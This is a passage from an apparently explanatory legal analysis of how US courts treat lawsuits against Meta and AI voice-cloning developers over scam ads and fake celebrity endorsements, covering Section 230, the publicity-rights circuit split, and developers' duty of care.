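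Nelson reluctantly followed precedent, but in a separate opinion he urged the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its broad reading of Section 230. Before the internet, a bookshop or other distributor could be liable for material it knew, or had reason to know, was unlawful. Nelson thought Congress had meant to hold online companies to the same rule. He warned that the current rule encourages "willful blindness" in companies that earn money from unlawful ads. If the court adopted his view, it would reject *Zeran*, and a platform could be liable for an ad it kept running after a celebrity complained.

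### The dispute over Meta's terms

The case returned to Judge Jeffrey White, who had to decide whether Meta had made any promise. In its terms of service, Meta told users "we will take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful content or conduct. In its community standards, it said it removes content that "purposefully deceives" or defrauds others. On September 22, 2025, White ruled that these were "unambiguous and well-defined promises", as Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) recounts.

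White held that the users had plausibly alleged a breach, because they accused Meta of courting scam advertisers and letting them return after closing their accounts. He also let the users argue that Meta had acted in bad faith, which could be a breach even if Meta had technically kept its promise. Meta's terms limited its liability, but White found that limit unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce. He dismissed the users' claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn them, this time for good (Atkins, 2025, *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads*).

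Seeborg disagrees with White about the terms. In *Bouck* he dismissed the contract claim because he read the terms mainly as rules for users, with only "aspirational" statements about what Meta would do. In January 2026 White allowed Meta to ask the Ninth Circuit for an early ruling, and the question is now before that court.

Meta told the appeals court that its standards govern users' conduct and do not impose obligations on the company. It also defended its limit on liability as reasonable for a free service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. Tech Justice Law, writing with five consumer and advertising groups, answered that Meta chose the mandatory word "will" and gave concrete examples, such as removing content and disabling accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reported in September that Meta had replied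 that it never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. The court had not decided by early December.

Meta is right that nobody could reasonably read the terms as a guarantee, but the users can win without one. If they prove that Meta told employees to ignore known scammers, it would be hard to call that "appropriate action" under any reading. Meta should win, however, if they prove only that some scams got through.

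In *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, Goldman objects that the phrase may only reserve Meta's right to act, and that a court would have to second-guess editorial decisions to say what is appropriate. He notes that Facebook did remove the advertiser who cheated Calise, but the advertiser came back under another name. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that platforms will write vague policies if judges treat every statement about safety as a contract, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Backs Meta In Fight Over Scam Ads*.

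The main weakness of the contract theory, as NetChoice has identified, is that a platform that loses can rewrite its terms, leaving users who join afterwards with no promise to enforce. The theory also does little for the people in the supplement case. Meta's promise to take action applies only if it learns of the content, and nobody had reported the ad, so the cheated viewer would have to rely on the statement about removing deceptive content. The actor could sue only as a user of the platform, and would have to show that a promise about scams covered the loss of an endorsement fee.

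### Consumer-protection suits

Consumer-protection law lets plaintiffs sue over Meta's public statements without proving that they form a contract. The Consumer Federation of America brought such a case on April 21, 2026, in the District of Columbia's Superior Court. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Accused of Promoting Scam Ads to Mislead Facebook Users* (2026) reported the lawsuit's central allegation, that Meta leads consumers to believe it vets every ad. According to Tech Justice Law's *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary by the Federation's lawyers, Meta identifies advertisers who are likely committing fraud and charges them more instead of removing them. District law lets a public-interest organisation sue on consumers' behalf, so the Federation doesn't have to be a victim itself.

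In June, Meta's *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argued that the court lacks jurisdiction and that the complaint states no valid claim. Ben Winters of the Federation says Meta relies heavily on its terms of service, which it interprets as barring any suit in the District. Meta therefore invokes its terms to limit lawsuits, while denying in *Calise* that the same documents impose duties on the company.

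The Federation's best answer to Section 230 is that Meta wrote its own statements about safety. Meta could stop misleading people by correcting those statements, without reviewing more ads, so a duty not to mislead them does not require it to monitor third-party content. But this argument limits what the Federation could win, because an order to describe ad review honestly would not require Meta to take down the ad with the fake actor. If the Federation asks for more screening, its case starts to resemble the claims that failed in *Calise* and *Suddeth*.

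Governments have begun to sue as well. The US Virgin Islands' consumer-affairs commissioner filed a complaint on December 23, 2025, and Santa Clara County in California followed on May 11, 2026. *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026), by the county's outside counsel, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, calls the county's case the first of its kind by a local civil prosecutor. The county accuses Meta of knowingly facilitating billions of scam ads and wants an injunction, civil penalties and restitution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over 'Scam' Advertisements* (2026).

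A government can seek penalties and refunds without persuading individual victims to sue over small losses, but it gets no special exemption from Section 230 when it brings a civil case under state law. The word "facilitates" could hurt the county's case, because Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth* as a complaint about facilitation. A California state court would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Calise*, but the state's supreme court read Section 230 just as broadly in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). The county has a better chance if it can show that Meta itself did something unfair, such as charging suspected scammers more and continuing to run their ads.

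The three users who sued Meta in September 2026 over cryptocurrency ads should avoid SLUSA, but they will need to show either that Meta helped create the ads or that it broke a duty of its own. In November, a maker of horse and pet grooming tools accused Meta of allowing Facebook ads for counterfeits that used images from the maker's website, according to Law360's *Meta Ads Lifted Images For Knockoff Products, Suit Says*. Courts elsewhere still dismiss scam-ad cases. In June, Judge George Russell in Baltimore held that Section 230 protected Meta from liability for fraudulent real-estate ads, MediaPost reported.

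### What a plaintiff must still prove

The table shows what the actor or the buyers in the supplement case would have to prove against the platform if Section 230 did not protect it.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Misappropriation, by the actor | The platform used the actor's identity to its own advantage, without consent, and caused an injury | Showing that the platform used the name, as well as the seller |
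| Aiding fraud, by a buyer | The seller committed fraud, and the platform knew about it and gave substantial assistance | The ad looks like lawful ones, and nobody had complained |
| Negligence, by a buyer | The platform owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the loss | California courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses |
| Breach of contract, by a buyer with an account | The platform made an enforceable promise and broke it, which caused the loss | The Ninth Circuit has yet to decide whether Meta's terms contain such a promise |
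| Consumer protection, by a buyer | The platform itself made a misleading statement or used an unfair practice, which caused a loss | The buyer may never have read what the platform said about safety |

The restriction on negligence claims could be a serious problem for buyers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover lost income from a gas company whose leak had driven residents away, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. A viewer who lost $400 on useless pills has also suffered only a financial loss. Seeborg let the *Bouck* investors' negligence claim proceed because Meta had allegedly helped make the ads, but a higher court might require more. A buyer who became ill from the pills would have a stronger claim.

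A claim for aiding fraud is harder to prove, but it offers buyers more. In California, people who jointly cause a financial loss can each owe the full amount, so a buyer who proved that the platform knowingly helped could collect the whole $400 from the platform, even if nobody found the seller.

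## Whether a stolen likeness counts as intellectual property under Section 230

A celebrity may be able to sue a platform over a fake endorsement even if the platform had no part in making the ad. Section 230(e)(2) says that nothing in Section 230 shall "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". If a state's right of publicity is such a law, Section 230 does not protect the platform from the celebrity's claim. Congress did not define intellectual property, and the two federal appeals courts that have directly decided the question disagree. The same claim against Meta could therefore be dismissed early in San Francisco but proceed in Philadelphia.

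The exception does not help cheated buyers, because fraud and consumer-protection laws are not intellectual property laws on either court's reading.

### The Ninth Circuit: federal law only

Perfect 10 published an adult magazine and website, and many of its models had assigned it their rights of publicity. It sued the web host CWIE and the card payment processor CCBill, alleging that some of their customers had posted stolen Perfect 10 pictures. The trial judge held that Section 230 did not bar the publicity claim, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. CCBill LLC* (2007).

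Judge Milan Smith reasoned that state intellectual property laws differ in their names, remedies and purposes, while people in every state can see the same web page. If each state's definition counted, one state with a broad law could reduce a website's protection everywhere. Smith thought this would defeat Congress's aim of shielding the internet from differing state rules, so the court read "intellectual property" to mean "federal intellectual property". When Perfect 10 asked for a rehearing, Smith added that, under the company's reading, no website would know whether it was protected until a court had ruled on the particular state law.

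### The Third Circuit: state law as well

Karen Hepp presents *Good Day Philadelphia* on a local Fox station. In 2018, colleagues told her that a photograph of her in a convenience store, taken without her knowledge, was circulating online. A dating app had used it in a Facebook ad that invited people to "meet and chat with single women near you". Hepp sued under Pennsylvania's publicity statute and common law, but the trial judge followed *CCBill* and dismissed her case. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived it by two votes to one in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021).

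Judge Thomas Hardiman relied on the words "any law", because Congress specified federal or state law elsewhere in the same subsection but not here. Facebook replied that the neighbouring exceptions include state laws only when those laws resemble a federal one. Hardiman thought this evidence supported both readings and could not override the phrase's natural meaning. He also rejected the argument that Congress wanted an unregulated market online, because markets depend on property rights.

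The court then had to decide whether Pennsylvania's statute concerns intellectual property. Hardiman surveyed dictionaries and found two legal ones, Black's and McCarthy's, that list publicity rights as intellectual property. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the earliest edition of Black's he quoted dates from 1999, three years after Congress passed Section 230. His comparison of publicity rights with trademarks is stronger. Both protect goodwill that someone has built up, and both can keep buyers from being misled. As early as 1907, a New Jersey court let Thomas Edison stop a company from using his picture to endorse a remedy he did not sell.

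Judge Robert Cowen dissented, doubting that Congress would protect platforms from state criminal law but leave them exposed to publicity laws, which vary widely. Some states protect only listed features such as a name or face, while others let celebrities sue over a catchphrase. He also pointed out that the ruling left Facebook unsure about Hepp's own common-law claim, which the majority sent back undecided. The majority also did not decide whether other states' publicity laws count as intellectual property laws.

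The Third Circuit has the better reading of the text. Smith never explained why "any law" leaves out state laws. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, but the intellectual property exception begins "Nothing in this section", so it applies to the overriding clause too. The Ninth Circuit's worry about unpredictable state laws is reasonable for fan pages and parodies, but less convincing for product ads, because states with publicity laws broadly agree that an advertiser needs consent to use someone's face.

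### Other courts and the Lanham Act

Other appeals courts have avoided the question. The First Circuit applied the exception to a Florida trademark claim in 2007 without discussing whether state law counts, and in 2016 it left the point open. The Eleventh Circuit did not need to decide it in a 2006 case about a Florida publicity claim. Trial judges in New Hampshire and New York have rejected *CCBill*, according to *Analyzing the Circuit Split over CDA Section 230(e)(2)* (2023). The New Hampshire judge did not believe that state claims would have a "devastating" effect on the internet. The judge also noted that the general consensus before *CCBill* had allowed such claims, according to *Preempting State IP claims* (Karl, 2008).

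A celebrity might avoid the split by suing for false endorsement under the federal Lanham Act, but not every Lanham Act claim qualifies for the exception. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), a software company accused a rival of false advertising for flagging its programs as threats. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception did not apply because the claim did not involve a trademark or any other intellectual property. Tushnet agrees with distinguishing the act's trademark claims from its false-advertising claims.

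False endorsement looks more like a trademark claim. It comes from the same clause of section 43(a) as unregistered trademark claims, and in *Downing* the Ninth Circuit treated a celebrity's persona as the mark. Hardiman also cited *Facenda v. NFL Films* (2008), a false-endorsement case about a sports narrator's voice, when describing trademark claims. But a celebrity cannot rely on this argument in California, where Chief Judge Seeborg held in *Suddeth* that the financial advisers' identity claims did not count as intellectual property claims.

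### *Anderson v. TikTok* and the choice of what to show

The Third Circuit has also narrowed Section 230 on grounds unrelated to intellectual property. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after TikTok recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued, and in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) the court held that Section 230 protects a company only from claims over other people's speech. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech because the Supreme Court had recently described curated feeds as expression by the platforms that compile them.

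Hepp could use the intellectual-property exception even if Facebook had shown its ads in random order, because the exception depends on the type of claim. *Anderson* instead depends on what the platform did, so it could also help a buyer who sues for negligence after an algorithm selects a fraudulent ad. *Anderson* conflicts with *Dyroff*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated recommendations as neutral tools. Goldman argues in *Courts Are Echoing The Third Circuit’s Repeal of Section 230* that plaintiffs in the Third Circuit can now always say they are suing over the platform's own expression.

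*Mike Huckabee's False-Advertising-Related Case Against Meta Can Go Forward* (Volokh, 2026) attributes the rule on publicity claims to the *Anderson* ruling, but the rule comes from *Hepp*.

### *Huckabee v. Meta*

Between April and June 2024, three Facebook ads used Mike Huckabee's name and image to sell CBD products, and some of his fans bought them. One ad reported that he was leaving his Christian television programme for a "greater purpose", and another described a "miracle" that had helped with his health problems. The third linked to an imitation of the Fox News website, where an article presented him as recommending CBD "as a God-fearing Christian". Huckabee says he has opposed marijuana and its derivatives all his life.

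On July 1, 2024, Mike Huckabee sued Meta in Delaware, where it is incorporated, under Arkansas's Frank Broyles Publicity Rights Protection Act. Under the act, anyone who commercially uses a person's name, voice or likeness without permission is liable for damages and profits. Online service providers are exempt unless they actually know of the violation or are aware of facts that make it "apparent".

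In *Huckabee v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), Judge Gregory Williams of the District of Delaware applied *Anderson* and rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's algorithms had decided which ads to put at the top of users' feeds. He therefore did not need to consider the intellectual-property exception. But he found nothing in the complaint to show that Meta knew the endorsements were fake, and he dismissed the case on November 18.

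Huckabee then offered a fuller complaint, alleging that Meta reviews every ad for authenticity and had once admitted that fake celebrity ads for CBD broke its rules. In June 2025 Williams refused to reopen the case. He wrote that a "handful of images" used without permission in the past did not show that Meta knew about the ones in this case, according to MediaPost's *Meta Battles Mike Huckabee Over Fake Endorsements*.

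The Third Circuit revived the Arkansas claim on June 23, 2026. Phipps (2026), in *Huckabee v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, wrote for three judges that Huckabee had offered the fuller complaint too late, but that the original was enough. Judge Peter Phipps considered three facts:

- It was odd for a lifelong opponent of CBD to endorse it. This raised doubts about the ads but did not show that Meta was aware of a violation.
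- Facebook had already run fake CBD endorsements by the television hosts Laura Ingraham, Jeanine Pirro and Sean Hannity, and the press had reported on them. Phipps thought this helped but was still not enough.
- One of Huckabee's ads led to the fake Fox News page. Together with the other two facts, this made it plausible that the violation was apparent to Meta.

The opinion is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later courts. Goldman, in *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts*, calls it inadequately reasoned. He asks how Facebook was supposed to know that the page was bogus, and why one bad link would alert it to problems with all three ads. Phipps did not answer the second question. The first is easier to answer, at least in part, because software can check whether a link labelled "FoxNews.com" leads to Fox's own address. Checking the page itself is less reliable, since scammers can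 show reviewers a harmless version.

The Ninth Circuit has been much less willing to find a violation "apparent". The copyright half of *CCBill* involved almost the same wording, and Smith held that even hosting a site named stolencelebritypics.com did not make infringement apparent, because the name could be a sales gimmick. But Smith was reviewing evidence after discovery, while Phipps had to assume that Huckabee's allegations were true.

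### Whether the platform used the likeness

Huckabee still has to show that Meta, and not only the CBD sellers, used his identity commercially. Phipps sent that issue back to Williams, and no ruling had emerged by early December. Meta argues that only the advertisers used it. Huckabee can point out that the act defines commercial use to include "advertising" and that Meta was paid to show the ads. The act's exemption for service providers that don't know of a violation also supports him, because Arkansas would hardly have needed it if a service provider could never be liable for carrying an ad.

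Courts have been more willing to find that a platform used someone's identity when the platform composed the ad itself. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), users complained that Facebook put their names and pictures in ads for things they had "liked". A federal judge in California let them sue under section 3344 and rejected a Section 230 defence, because Facebook had turned their clicks into endorsements. By contrast, in May 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal of an Illinois publicity claim over posts in a Facebook group about dating. The man who sued had not alleged that anyone used his likeness for a commercial purpose, according to Law360's *7th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Facebook Dating Defamation Suit Against Meta* (2026).

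Hepp's case shows how much a platform loses when it cannot rely on Section 230, even if it might eventually win. Back in the trial court, Facebook argued that it was a "mere conduit" for someone else's ad. In April 2022 the judge refused to dismiss the case, leaving what Facebook knew and whether the ad was commercial to be explored in discovery. Goldman (2022), in *Facebook Can’t Shake Publicity Rights Claim*, notes that defendants lose every publicity case in the advertising-law casebook he co-wrote. He thinks that record often pushes defendants to settle, even when they have good defences.

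### The supplement ad in California and Pennsylvania

Suppose the actor sues the platform in federal court over the clip the seller uploaded, first in California and then in Pennsylvania. The table shows whether Section 230 would block each claim and, for comparison, a claim by the cheated viewer.

| Claim over the uploaded clip | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, under a state publicity statute | Blocked by *CCBill* | Not blocked under Pennsylvania's statute; undecided for other states' |
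| Actor, under common law | Blocked by *CCBill* | Undecided under *Hepp*, but may survive under *Anderson* |
| Actor, for false endorsement | Uncertain after *Enigma* and *Suddeth* | Probably not blocked |
| Viewer, for negligence | Blocked by *Calise* | May survive under *Anderson* |

In California, the actor's best state-law argument still concerns the ten variants that the platform's own tool wrote. To sue over the clip itself, the actor would need to use the Lanham Act, and would probably have to prove that the platform contributed to the seller's violation. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York held that a marketplace had to know about particular listings of counterfeit jewellery to be liable, and that knowing some sellers offered fakes was not enough. Nobody had reported the supplement ad, so the actor would probably lose that claim.

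The actor would have a stronger case in Pennsylvania but might still lose. The state's statute protects people whose identity has commercial value built up through "time, effort, and money", which describes an actor well. But it exempts businesses that publish ads for others unless they had actual knowledge of the unauthorised use. The actor would struggle to meet even the looser Arkansas standard, because actors often endorse joint pills and this ad didn't link to a fake news page.

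A complaint would change the result in Pennsylvania. If the actor sent the platform proof that the endorsement was fake and the platform kept running the ad, the actor could show that the platform knew. In California, the same complaint would not revive the state publicity claims over the clip, because Section 230 protects platforms even after notice. Goldman notes that Huckabee apparently never sent a takedown request, although he learned of the ads in about May 2024 and Facebook did not remove them until June.

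The actor may not be free to choose the court. Meta's terms, for example, send users' disputes to California, and a federal court that receives a transferred case generally follows its own circuit's reading of federal law. The actor could therefore lose the exception if the case moved from Philadelphia to San Francisco. Pennsylvania courts may also lack jurisdiction over smaller platforms. Hepp had sued Reddit and Imgur over posts of the same photograph, but the Third Circuit dismissed those claims because the companies' business in the state had no strong connection with the posts.

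### What would end the split

The Supreme Court could settle the question, but it declined to hear Perfect 10's appeal in 2007 (Law Journal Newsletters, 2012). The disagreement was less clear then because the First Circuit had only assumed that state law counts. A celebrity who loses in the Ninth Circuit solely because of *CCBill* would now give the justices a suitable case. A platform's appeal from the Third Circuit would be less suitable, since *Anderson* might defeat the platform's Section 230 defence anyway.

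A larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges could also overrule *CCBill*, though an ordinary three-judge panel cannot. Congress could end the dispute by adding "federal" or "federal or state" to the exception. The NO FAKES bill would settle it only for the federal right the bill creates. Congress's choice between those wordings would also determine whether state replica laws, such as Illinois's rule on helpers, can apply to a platform that did not help make the ad.

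## Whether the developer of a generative model owes a duty of care

The company whose software clones a celebrity's voice usually sells neither the advertised product nor the ad space, and it may never see the finished ad. Some campaigners still want it to pay for fake endorsements if it did not require proof of the celebrity's consent. To be liable in negligence, the company must owe a duty of care to the people its customers impersonate or cheat, and no published American decision appears to have held that a developer does.

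The closest lawsuits concern a developer's own use of someone's voice or face, where liability is most likely. Liability is less certain for a company that builds or markets a tool mainly to copy particular people. It is least certain for the developer of a general-purpose model, which has many lawful uses but can also produce digital replicas.

### Developers that used the likeness themselves

Reface, an app from the Ukrainian company NeoCortext, lets users swap faces with celebrities in film and television clips. Clips from the free version carried a watermark, which users could remove by paying $5.99 a week or $36.99 for life. Kyland Young, a former reality-television contestant, argued in the *Young v. NeoCortext Complaint* (2023) that the free clips were advertisements for the paid version. He sued under section 3344, California's publicity statute, because nobody had asked for his consent.

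A federal judge refused to dismiss *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* in September 2023, according to Knowing Machines. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2024, in a ruling that does not bind later courts. NeoCortext denied that it had knowingly used Young's likeness, but its users could search for particular people in a database that contained clips of him. The judges thought this was enough to infer knowledge. They also held that a jury could reject the defence that the Reface app had transformed Young's likeness into something new, since the clips showed him in the role that had made him known. No later ruling or settlement had emerged by early December 2026.

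The voice-cloning company Lovo faced a broader set of claims. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, had sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400 respectively. They alleged that the buyers worked for Lovo, hid that fact, and promised to use the recordings only for research or internal test scripts. Lehrman later heard what sounded like his voice narrating a podcast. Lovo was offering that voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow", and Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman".

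In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken let the actors sue under New York's Civil Rights Law, reading "voice" in the statute to include a clone. Giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo. Oetken also eased the statute's one-year deadline for suing, because Lovo's software kept producing new recordings in the same voices and each might count as a new publication that restarts the deadline.

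Oetken also allowed a consumer-protection claim. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in whatever they generated, but Oetken thought a subscriber who used one of the clones commercially without the actor's written consent could also be liable. The actors lost their false-endorsement claim because they sold their voices as a service, so the voices were mainly products rather than signs of who stood behind a product. Oetken distinguished this from cases in which an advertiser exploits a celebrity's identity, so his ruling should do little harm to a false-endorsement claim by a film star whose clone is used to advertise pills.

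Suing a small developer can yield as little compensation as suing a seller who has disappeared, and the actors suing Lovo may never collect anything. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets, on May 27, 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the lawsuit the next day. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

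Audiobook narrators made similar accusations against ElevenLabs in a Delaware federal court in August 2024, alleging that the company had cloned their voices and let customers use them as "Bella" and "Adam", according to Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024). Their claims covered misappropriation, the right of publicity, and copyright rules against breaking digital locks and removing ownership information. *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they’ve reached a settlement* (2025), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reported that the two sides settled after mediation. In November 2025 the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025), which ended the claims permanently and left each side to pay its own legal costs. The judge had refused to move the case to New York, but no ruling on the publicity claims had emerged.

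In all three cases the developer allegedly chose whose voice or face to offer. In the hypothetical fake joint-pill ad, the seller chose the actor, uploaded the recording and wrote the script. The developer earned a fee but did not advertise with the actor's voice or offer it to other customers. A court would probably find that the seller, not the developer, used the voice.

### Tools aimed at particular people

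A website that offers a ready-made "Mark Cuban voice" is closer to Lovo than to a general cloning tool, even if one of its users uploaded the voice. The site puts the voice in a public catalogue and, like Reface, lets customers search for the person by name. It could argue that Section 230 protects it from liability for what users upload. That defence is stronger for the stored recording than for new speech the site's own software generates from it. Tennessee's tool clause and the NO FAKES bill are aimed mainly at products of this kind.

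Marketing can also expose the developer of a general-purpose tool to liability. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that file-sharing companies could be liable for their users' copyright infringement because they had promoted their software for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertised its product by showing a cloned film star selling vitamins could be liable for the fake endorsements its users make.

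Lovo's marketing was harder to classify. According to the actors' complaint, the company warned customers against imitating celebrities, but a co-founder said that users could "make that voice say anything that you want", and the paid plans expressly covered advertising. These statements and terms don't invite anyone to fake an endorsement, but a jury might doubt how seriously Lovo meant the warning.

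### Duty and foreseeability

To win a negligence claim against the developer in the joint-pill case, the actor or a cheated buyer would first have to persuade a judge that the developer owed them a duty of care.

In California, people generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk. The state's supreme court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that they usually have no duty to protect someone from another person's wrongdoing unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Judges can limit a duty for policy reasons, such as a weak connection between the conduct and the injury or a heavy burden on useful activities.

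The developer would argue that a criminal misused a lawful product. Its best California precedent may be *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using FaceTime on an iPhone crashed into a family's car, killing a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a way to lock a phone while its owner was driving but had not installed it. A state appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty, because the crash had much more to do with the driver's choice than with the missing feature. A developer of voice-cloning software could add that audiobook producers and people losing their speech to disease also use it, and that a duty to everyone the software is used to impersonate would restrict those users too.

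The actor would answer that the developer did more than leave out a safety feature, because its servers used a recording of the actor to generate speech that the actor never uttered. *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), a New Hampshire case, supports this view. An information broker had sold a woman's workplace address to a man who was stalking her, and he killed her there. The state's supreme court held that a broker must use reasonable care before selling a third person's private information to a client, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable. A developer that sells a voice clone likewise sells a client something taken from a third person.

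The reasoning in *Docusearch* applies better to a company that specialises in voice cloning than to one whose model makes all kinds of video, because the specialist receives a recording of one voice and can ask whose it is. But the broker's customer in that case committed murder, and judges are more willing to recognise a duty to prevent violence than a duty to prevent the loss of an endorsement fee.

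Foreseeability should be the easier part of the argument for a duty of care. In January 2024 someone used ElevenLabs' software to imitate President Biden in calls telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in a primary. Two months later OpenAI previewed a voice-cloning model that needed only 15 seconds of audio, but held back a wide release because of the risk of misuse. A developer whose own terms forbid cloning without consent would struggle to argue that it could not foresee such cloning.

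### The seller's fraud, causation and financial loss

The seller's fraud came between the clone and the buyers' losses. An independent crime often relieves an earlier careless person of liability, but not when that crime is the risk that made the conduct careless. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room is still partly to blame if the stranger steals from the guest. If consent checks exist to stop impersonation, an impersonator's fraud should not excuse a developer for leaving them out.

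Causation is a better defence, because the claimant has to show that a proper check would probably have prevented the harm. The joint-pill seller might have made the same ad on another website that had no check, or with a free model on a home computer. This defence therefore helps each developer more when its competitors are careless. It will weaken if most commercial tools adopt checks, though free models would remain an alternative.

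A buyer who lost only money would also face California's restriction on negligence claims for purely financial losses. An exception covers some transactions that the defendant intended to affect the claimant, but the voice-cloning developer had no particular pill buyer in mind. A viewer who became ill from the pills would avoid the restriction, although many steps separate the cloning of a voice from that illness.

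The actor's lost fee is also a financial loss. The actor could argue that the developer also invaded a legal right in his or her identity, but judges may be unwilling to protect that right through negligence. Section 3344 requires a knowing use, but a negligence claim would hold the developer liable for a use it did not know about. In New York, Oetken held that the Civil Rights Law displaces common-law claims over the unauthorised use of someone's identity, and dismissed the actors' claims for unjust enrichment and conversion. A negligence claim over the same clone would probably be dismissed too.

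### Consent checks and other precautions

If a court recognised a duty, a jury would ask what a reasonable developer would have done. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in early 2025. Four, from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. Users only had to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI did more to prevent misuse. Descript, for instance, asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement.

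The joint-pill seller could not have made the actor read out such a statement. A determined seller might clone the actor's voice on a website with weaker checks and have the clone read it. Requiring the statement would still stop people who are in a hurry or have little technical skill.

The developer could not win merely by showing that most competitors also used a tick box. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner lost barges in a storm after failing to fit working radios, which would have received weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held that a whole industry can be careless.

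American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. If one clone in 100,000 led to a fraud that took $800,000 from buyers, as the joint-pill seller did, the expected loss would be $8 per clone. A check that stopped half of these frauds would be worth up to $4 per clone, and asking a customer to record a sentence should cost less. If only one clone in ten million led to such a fraud, the check would be worth four cents, and the inconvenience to honest customers might outweigh the benefit. The result depends on the rate of misuse, which developers are better placed than claimants to measure.

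Developers can also block the cloning of well-known voices, as ElevenLabs began doing for some politicians in 2024. A list of blocked voices can protect a celebrity such as Mark Cuban, but it can't cover every oncologist whose patients might buy a fake cure. Protecting doctors requires a check that applies to all voices.

Makers of general-purpose models rely more on rules about output. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Its Sora 2 video model, launched in September 2025, let people decide who could use their likeness, but users still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston. OpenAI strengthened its controls within weeks, after Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained. In February 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance promised better safeguards after its Seedance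 2.0 model generated a realistic video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt.

Federal courts do not accept a safety measure that a developer added after the harm as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from fixing problems. They can admit evidence of the measure to prove that it was feasible, if the developer denies this.

### Product liability after *Garcia*

Product-liability law might let a claimant avoid some of the argument over duty, because the seller of a defective product can be liable for injuries to bystanders as well as customers. Megan Garcia made product-liability claims against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google.

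In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let Garcia's main claims proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" within it. Conway also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. The defendants' free-speech defence failed at that stage (Winston & Strawn, 2025).

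Google remained a defendant partly as the alleged maker of a component. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. This could matter for cloning apps built on another company's model. A supplier that helps integrate its model into the app resembles Google in Garcia's account and has a weaker defence than one that sells the same access to every customer.

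The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) considers *Garcia* part of a wider trend in which courts look at how software works and no longer accept that it can never be a product. But Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The case also involved no fraudulent customer, because the chatbot dealt directly with the person who died.

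A claimant in the joint-pill case could call the missing consent check a design defect, since it concerns how the tool works rather than the content of any recording. The developer would reply that the harm came from the script, which is expression. Even if the claimant won that argument, strict product liability usually excludes purely financial losses. The theory would therefore be much more useful to a buyer who became ill than to the actor or a buyer who only lost $400.

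### Helping the seller: *Taamneh* and *Cox*

A developer that owed no duty of care could still be liable for knowingly helping the seller, but the Supreme Court has made such claims harder to bring. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies had helped the group by carrying and recommending its posts.

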